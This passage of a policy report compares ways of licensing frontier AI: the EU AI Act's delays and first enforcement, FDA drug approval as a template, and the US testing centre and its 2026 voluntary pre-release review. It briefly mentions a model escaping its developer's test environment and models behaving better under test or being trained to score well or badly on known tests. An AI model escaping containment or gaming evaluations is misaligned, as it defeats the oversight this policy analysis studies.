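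The Omnibus therefore postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have begun. Companies that had already spent money preparing for August had little warning that they could have waited, and those that had neglected to prepare lost nothing.

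The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed, largely because the code was available in place of a standard. The code was easier to produce because it required agreement on procedures and let companies set the hardest numbers themselves. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready by August 2025. A licensing law could copy this arrangement by setting interim requirements that apply on a fixed date whether or not the final standards exist.

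However, the Omnibus has made it harder to turn the code into binding rules. The Commission used to be able to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union, which might have made it apply to companies that had not signed. The amendments removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds the code inadequate, or wait for a harmonised standard. But Schuett and colleagues proposed tightening the requirements later, and the EU has given up one of the simpler ways to do that.

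### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its investigatory powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler notes that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 a developer must still answer, and the Commission can fine it for refusing or for giving misleading information.

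In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic among those the AI Office had written to. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to them because the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient. Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A licensing official could have refused a licence on the basis of that opinion, whereas Virkkunen's staff would first have to build a case before acting on it.

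By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, a withdrawal or a formal investigation under these rules. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is only weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to act. The Commission faces political pressure in both directions. Soares reports that researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early, and that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law.

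Legal experts also dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. The wording offers some support to each side. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", which should include an escape during testing. But the Act's strongest powers concern a model's availability on the market, and withdrawing a model from sale does nothing to contain one that has escaped from its developer's test environment.

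## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas an AI developer may release a model in Europe unless the Commission stops it. Supporters of an AI licence cite the FDA's system more often than any other. In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, recommended that Congress create an FDA-like regime for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists seven proposals for AI licences that follow the same pattern, including Smith's and one from Microsoft. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* cites a January 2022 American poll in which 52% supported similar pre-approval for certain AI systems.

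Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. Then, in May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said he wanted future models released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The National Law Review reported that the administration was considering requiring government clearance for some frontier models. The order that President Trump signed in June instead provided for a voluntary review of up to a month (Fortune, 2026).

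### From animal tests to the pharmacy

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The FDA makes that decision at more than one point.

A company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before giving it to people, the company needs the FDA to accept it as an "investigational new drug". In phase I trials, doctors look for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease. In phases II and III, they give the drug to patients, usually in growing numbers, to find out whether it works and how safe it is. The trials take years because patients differ in age, genetics, diet and earlier treatment, and most drugs that enter human testing fail, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

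If the results are good, the company submits an application with its trial data and details of how it makes the drug. FDA specialists write separate assessments of the medicine, chemistry, statistics and pharmacology. The agency then approves the drug or sends a letter listing the deficiencies, which the company can correct before resubmitting. Of the applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*.

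Most weak drugs never reach the application stage. The FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) reports an average of nearly 12,000 active commercial permissions for human testing in 2023 and 2024, but only 128 applications for approval filed in 2024. These figures do not give a success rate, because a drug can spend several years in trials, but they show that the FDA supervises far more products than it is asked to approve for sale.

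After approval, the FDA can require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. It also collects reports of "adverse events", such as a patient's unexpected liver failure. The post-approval stage is the weakest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator that let a developer postpone a difficult test until after release might also wait years for the result.

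### Substantial evidence

A 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs are effective as well as safe. The proof must be "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. In a controlled study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else, such as a dummy pill. A court overturned the EPA's asbestos rule in 1991 because the agency had not provided "substantial evidence" for it, but in drug approval the company must provide the evidence.

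STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* explains that the FDA interpreted the law as requiring two trials. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial through luck, its chance of looking effective in two independent trials is 1 in 1,600.

Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 this became the default. Prasad and Makary (2026) write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that confirmatory evidence can include animal models, data from a related use of the drug and knowledge of how it works. The FDA's review divisions can still make exceptions case by case. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* stresses that the FDA changed its policy without any change to the statute. In June the agency issued revised draft guidance on when one trial is enough. Arnold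 & Porter expects the guidance to broaden the single-trial route (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

The new default is probably weaker when the confirmation comes from a study in mice, since many drugs that work in animals fail in people. The change matters less when one large trial has a very clear result. Either way, a drug company knows much more about what it has to prove than an applicant who must show that a model is "robustly aligned". The company can also ask the FDA to assess the design of a trial before starting it, and the agency aims to answer 90% of these requests within 45 days.

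### Fees in return for deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. *PDUFA*, by the biotechnology trade association BIO, reports that patients often waited years for new treatments and that many medicines were approved abroad first. BIO has an interest in faster reviews, but the FDA also describes the delays as a big concern.

Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay user fees, and the FDA would hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. Today it aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months of filing and 90% of priority applications within six. Filing comes about two months after the company submits its documents. If the agency misses one of these targets, the drug stays off the market.

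Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines and the extra money were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The FDA's spending on drug review rose from $135 million in the early 1990s to $1.76 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, without adjusting for inflation. Fees covered 7% of the cost in 1993 and 77% in 2025, or $1.36 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. Drug review took 5,153 staff-years in 2025, up from 4,461 in 2021. The FDA spends more than a hundred times as much on drug review as the US testing centre has available for evaluating AI models.

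RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 and one without costs half as much. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each eligible product on the market. A small business can get a waiver for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt. Waivers and exemptions covered about 43% of applications in 2025, so a high standard fee need not keep new companies out.

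Frontier AI developers could afford similar fees. Splitting the $84 million that IFP considered the minimum for the testing centre across 30 models a year would mean a fee of $2.8 million per model, or about 1% of a $300 million training budget. A licensing body would cost more, but even a fee several times larger would be small compared with the cost of training.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

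Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Carson Ezell, investigated whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. He, medical student Evan James Zucker and professor of medicine Jerry Avorn published their results in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They collected approval times for all the new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They looked for changes in the timing of approvals after the deadlines were introduced, and compared the later safety records of drugs approved shortly before a deadline with those of other drugs.

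A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. In the original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted in a 151-page memo that the team had omitted four or five black box warnings, but argued that the agency had missed "a whole bunch" itself. He also released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 as 15% of the 88 approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

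At the corrected rates, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had later problems, as did about 11 of the others. At the lower rate, four or five of the 88 would have had problems, so the finding depends on about nine drugs. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. But approval dates were not assigned at random, and reviewers may have taken all the available time on drugs that already looked risky. The study is therefore good evidence of a link between deadlines and later problems, but weaker evidence that haste caused them.

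A review deadline would be more dangerous if missing it meant automatic permission, as it would under the American AI Security Act. An FDA reviewer who needs more time can miss the deadline, but an overworked reviewer under the Act would have to choose between signing off a hurried review and allowing the model's release without one.

### Whether fees make the FDA dependent

Critics argued early on that user fees created a dangerous conflict of interest, because the FDA would rely on drug companies for money. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) reports that the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, and that Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. The current authority to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027. The companies can therefore regularly ask for faster reviews from an agency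 that cannot easily do without their money.

BIO (2026) replies that the fees supplement public money, do not change any safety standard and do not force the FDA to take shortcuts. The law supports part of this reply. The FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews. In 2025, the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. The agency pools the fees, so a company does not pay the salary of the person reviewing its drug.

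Approving a drug also brings the FDA little or no extra money. A company pays the application fee on submission, whatever the FDA decides. The FDA also charges an annual fee on approved products, but it sets that fee to raise a total calculated in advance, so an additional approval mainly divides the same total among more products.

The critics have a better case about the negotiations. All ten review goals in the FDA's performance report measure how quickly the agency decides, and none measures how many approved drugs later need a warning. An agency that must show good results to renew its funding has a reason to protect its measured results. The 2008 study is consistent with this, though it can't show that the fees themselves were responsible.

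An AI regulator would depend on far fewer payers than the FDA, which collected annual fees on 2,781 products in 2025. If six developers shared the cost of an AI licensing office equally and one stopped building frontier models, the office would lose a sixth of its fee income. Congress could reduce this dependence by setting the fee itself, without negotiating it with the companies, and by covering any shortfall from taxes.

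### The staff cuts of 2025

Fee income did not protect the FDA's staff. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the agency would cut roughly 18% of its workforce. BioCentury's *FDA hit by massive cuts* (2025) reported that the acting commissioner and a small group had planned the cuts without consulting the directors of the FDA's centres. The 3,500 jobs lost included some in the office that handles records such as new applications, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews*. The FDA later said it had lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025, as Gingery (2026) reported in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*.

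The agency nevertheless recorded 5,153 staff-years in 2025, more than the year before. A staff-year total adds up hours over the whole fiscal year and includes paid leave, so it is a poor guide to how many reviewers remained at the end of the year. The FDA also finished the year with $414 million in unspent fees, up from $297 million, so fee income was not the constraint.

The effect on reviews was smaller than many had feared. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises an Endpoints News analysis of all 53 novel drugs approved in 2025, which found that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines. The analysis excludes drugs the FDA delayed or rejected. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* gives less favourable figures from the bank RBC. The table includes these figures and the FDA's own results.

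| Measure | Earlier | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Review goals met (FDA) | 10 of 10 for applications received in fiscal 2024 | 8 of 10 for fiscal 2025 (preliminary) |
| Deadlines missed (RBC) | 4% on average | 11% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Approval rate (RBC) | About 87% | 73% in the third quarter of 2025 |

One quarter's figures can be unusual, and a lower approval rate might reflect weaker applications. None of these measures shows whether the remaining reviewers missed anything. In the 2008 study, the safety problems appeared only after patients had used the drugs, so evidence about drugs approved in 2025 will take years to accumulate.

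### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug is a fixed substance that a company tests for a stated use against an agreed measure. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval workable, and conclude that it may not yet. They take no position on whether drug approval is good policy.

Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same active ingredient, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But an AI model's developer, or a customer who has the weights, can retrain it or connect it to new tools within a day. If Tarn AI's model passes its tests in March and Tarn retrains it in April, the March results may no longer apply. The regulator would also struggle to apply an incident report about one version to another.

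A frontier model has no single stated use. The same model may debug software, explain a blood test and find a way into a bank's network. The FDA can handle AI when the use is narrow. *Certified Safe* notes that the agency had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. A program that looks for tumours on scans has a defined task, and doctors can check its answers.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a Substack essay, argues that pre-approval would hold up every valuable use of a general-purpose model because of a few dangerous ones. It adds that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A standard drug review of about a year would take up most of that time, even without counting the trials that come first. This short lifespan is a convincing objection to copying the FDA's timetable, but a much weaker one to a review that takes a few weeks.

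The lack of an agreed measure is more serious. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and doctors know which blood tests reveal the damage. If Tarn put 3,000 questions to its model and got no dangerous answers, it could not be as confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 would be dangerous in use. The calculation holds only if the test resembles ordinary use, and a criminal will look for the one question that works and can share it with thousands of others.

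Carpenter and Ezell compare deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Supervisors ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers can likewise miss dangers they have not imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Drug regulators sometimes rely on indirect measures too, such as tumour growth instead of survival, but they can check those measures against what later happens to patients. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators is perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

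Enforcement would also be harder for AI than for drugs. A drug that fails its trials poses little danger in storage, whereas someone could steal and run a model that its developer had decided not to release. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market, but AI has few comparable institutions. Cloud providers could do part of this work by reporting large training runs. The small number of frontier developers also helps, as long as training remains too expensive for most other companies.

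### What still carries over

A company that cannot sell its product until a regulator is satisfied will do more tests than it otherwise would, whether or not the product is a drug, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a barrier to the market is a stronger incentive than a fine, which a rich technology company can treat as a regular expense. Frontier developers would also have reason to maintain a good reputation with the regulator, since they would soon need approval for another model.

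The FDA's permission to begin human trials fits AI better than its final approval of a drug. A company needs this permission before giving the drug to the first volunteer, when nobody knows whether it will ever go on sale. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a developer connects a model to its internal systems, then let the developer expand access in phases. Tarn might start with 50 testers on an isolated network, then move on to its own engineers and later to a few thousand customers. Each phase would produce evidence for the next, although a harmless month with 50 testers would reveal little about what a determined attacker could do.

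The FDA's approach to reporting would also suit AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* describes how drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency prepares for public release, and how the agency keeps a database of adverse incidents. An AI regulator could start collecting incident reports before it could reliably test for any of the problems reported. Carpenter and Ezell warn that medicine took decades to develop a standard system for collecting such reports.

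In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed and unsuitable for fast-moving AI. But he thinks an established process with technical grounds, published reasons and a right of appeal could be better than the administration's improvised decisions about frontier models. A government could adopt those protections without ten-month reviews.

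The drug system developed slowly. A 1906 law let the government act against most drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Better statistics and pharmacology made the later rules possible, and public health crises helped bring them about. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reports, could likewise produce the knowledge needed for a stricter system. They also acknowledge the main risk of waiting: the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. That risk is a reason to require permission for the most dangerous activities, such as giving an untested model access to real networks, even before AI tests are as good as drug tests.

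## The US model-testing centre and voluntary review before release

The US testing centre for AI models sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. The centre would probably do the technical work of any federal licence, but it has no power to keep a model off the market, whereas an FDA reviewer who doubts a drug can block it.

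The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then President Trump had ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports.

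According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre's tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, help companies write voluntary standards, and check foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses. Congress has never put these tasks into law, so an administration can change them without a vote of Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to act on the centre's findings.

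### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The administration gave most of the responsibility for reviewing new models to other agencies. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing a review. It gave them 60 days and required them to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The order does not mention the testing centre.

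The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

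Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. Tarn AI can work out from its training plan whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but it cannot work out whether it will exceed the secret score on a test it has not seen, so it has to ask the government. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the order would not apply to a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

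The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. If Tarn handed over its model on 1 March, it could give the partners access on 31 March and everyone else access later. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that it would hinder American competitiveness, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. Some companies had wanted about 14, Open Magazine's *Trump Administration Eyes Government Screening of Frontier AI Models Ahead of Launch* reported. A month is long enough to run thousands of automated hacking exercises, but probably too short for testers to find a serious weakness, wait for the developer to fix it and repeat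 all the tests.

The order does not specify what the government should do with the results. It sets no pass mark, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that officials get no power to stop a launch. The firm still considers the order a deeper intervention than President Biden's 2023 order, which required some developers to share test results but not the models themselves.

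Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The statement limits only that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers against two Anthropic models.

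A company may also feel that it has little choice about a voluntary review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order does not penalise companies for staying out, but expect that those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' models. Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the choice of partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

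### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The first big test came in late June, before the framework existed, when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

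OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026, citing Bloomberg). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote more bluntly in a staff memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

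Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including network defenders.

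The complaint is strong. It makes sense to let defenders use a hacking model before criminals can get it, and somebody has to choose the defenders, but the government published no criteria for its choices. If it approved one security company and rejected a competitor, the approved company could offer its clients a better product during the preview, and the rejected one would have no decision to appeal. OpenAI did not name its partners, so outsiders could not check whether officials had favoured anyone.

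During the 13-day preview, the testing centre ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and the model went on general sale two days later. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted", that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies, and that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

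Legally, the official was right. OpenAI would have broken no known law by ignoring the request, so this was not a licence. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, and any company would have taken that into account. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

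An informal regime can be quick, and 13 days is much less than the eight months that the Center for AI Policy's four permits might have taken. The officials could move quickly partly because they did not have to write down a standard, give reasons or prepare for an appeal. A company that gets a favourable answer in two weeks may not mind this, but one that gets no answer cannot find out what to change.

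### An unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the early-August deadline but did not publish it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

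On 4 August officials showed the framework to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported. People briefed on the meetings described its contents to Axios for a *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is a closed one, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.
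- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

The security rules are the most concrete part, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no equivalent. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the test results more likely to apply to the version customers get, but the review comes too late to prevent theft or an escape during earlier tests.

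The definition of a covered model is clearly underspecified. A source in another Axios *Scoop* (2026) said the government was in effect telling developers "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. This may be enough for the five or six leading companies, which can telephone an official, but Tarn may not know whom to call. Axios' sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would be left out altogether, and companies that the White House had not invited did not know what the framework contained. Even the invited companies could not scan or photograph it, so they were relying largely on memory.

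The exemption for open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. It may reflect the difficulty of reviewing models that foreign companies publish, or a wish not to burden American companies. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was having second thoughts within a day of the meeting.

The framework also lacks a process for companies to report incidents publicly. The White House told Axios that it was still working with industry on how to implement the framework.

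OpenAI has since submitted a stronger model, Astra, which was the first to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Altman called the review "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that the government examined Astra and that OpenAI released it, but not what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

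### What the budget buys

Congress gave the testing centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. A pending House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will need closer to $100 million.

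Obernolte proposed an amendment for the full $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources instead attributed the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

Pay is also a problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July that the people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". This might work for researchers who want to spend two years in public service, but someone who plans to return to an AI company has a reason not to upset that company.

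A rough calculation shows how much reviewing these sums would pay for. Suppose that:

- 60% of the budget goes on staff, and the rest on computing, secure facilities and everything else
- each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits
- half the staff review new models, while the others work on standards, research and foreign systems
- a review takes eight people the full 30 days

The number of reviews the centre can run at once is then

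(budget × 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (8 × $250,000)

or one for roughly every $6.7 million. The table rounds down to whole teams.

| Annual budget | Staff | Reviewers | Reviews in one 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (regular funding) | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| $15 million (with half the loan) | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 48 | 24 | 3 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 240 | 120 | 15 |

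The staff numbers are calculated from the assumptions and are not the centre's actual headcount. With ten windows a year, which leaves some time for holidays and for improving the tests, $10 million would pay for ten reviews and $20 million for thirty. Either number might be enough for a handful of leading developers if they spaced out their launches, but they do not. In June 2026 officials were dealing with the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and at $10 million one of them would have had to wait or launch without a review.

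The number of reviews the centre could run at once depends heavily on pay. If it had to spend $500,000 per employee to compete with AI companies, the $20 million in the bill would support one review at a time, the same as $10 million would at the lower salary. If each review took 16 people, $10 million would not pay for one full team.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, is much larger. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the American budget as about one-eighth of the British. The two funding ratios probably differ because the first seems to include the loan and the second does not. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, close to the $84 million that IFP considered the minimum for the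 American centre. Under the assumptions above, a budget of that size would pay for 12 or 13 reviews at once.

The British institute also has more public findings. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none from the American centre. This is weak evidence about the American testers' skill, because officials had by then told the centre to stop publishing and it may have reported problems privately. Transformer writes that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its work on AI safety.

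The British institute also has no power to regulate. Apart from money, its advantage is that other parts of the government use its work. It works with the national cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

### Directors, publications and influence

The American centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the third chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department said then that it could name a permanent director within weeks, but in November it still had not, and the head of NIST was also running the centre.

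Burns's removal illustrates a problem for any licensing body. An administration that is fighting with an AI company may not trust the company's former staff. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would protect a director from being dismissed for that reason, but only Congress could provide it.

In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Asked about the dispute, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and the whole administration was working closely together.

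The agencies finished the framework in August, but the centre was still not publishing assessments in November, although members of Congress had asked why. A two-month pause while the agencies set up a new process would have been understandable, and some results should stay secret, such as a working method of attacking a bank. But without published assessments, outside researchers cannot point out flaws in the centre's tests, and customers have only the developer's account of how safe a model is.

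In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press, two former government officials said in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

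Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both are possible, and there is no public evidence so far that anyone has changed a test result. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on the risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

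The explanation about coordination is plausible, because the centre's findings had not been reaching the decision-makers, or had not mattered to them. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the model offline, but that the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. The decision came out of a contest among senior officials, business leaders and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Transformer describes the centre's role in the GPT-5.6 decision as equally marginal. The centre tested that model before the public launch, so its results may have reassured someone, but Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios did not have to act on them.

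Moving three officials to a nearby office might get their reports read, but it would not oblige anyone to act on them, and it would make technical judgements harder to distinguish from political ones. A licensing law could address both problems by leaving the centre where it is, requiring it to send its findings to the deciding official, and requiring that official to publish reasons for departing from them.

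H.R. 9363 would go less far, giving the centre a basis in law, which might help it recruit and would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Transformer expects the centre to do much the same work as now with a little more money. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether to give it more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with delaying a profitable product.

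## The June 2026 export licence on two Anthropic models

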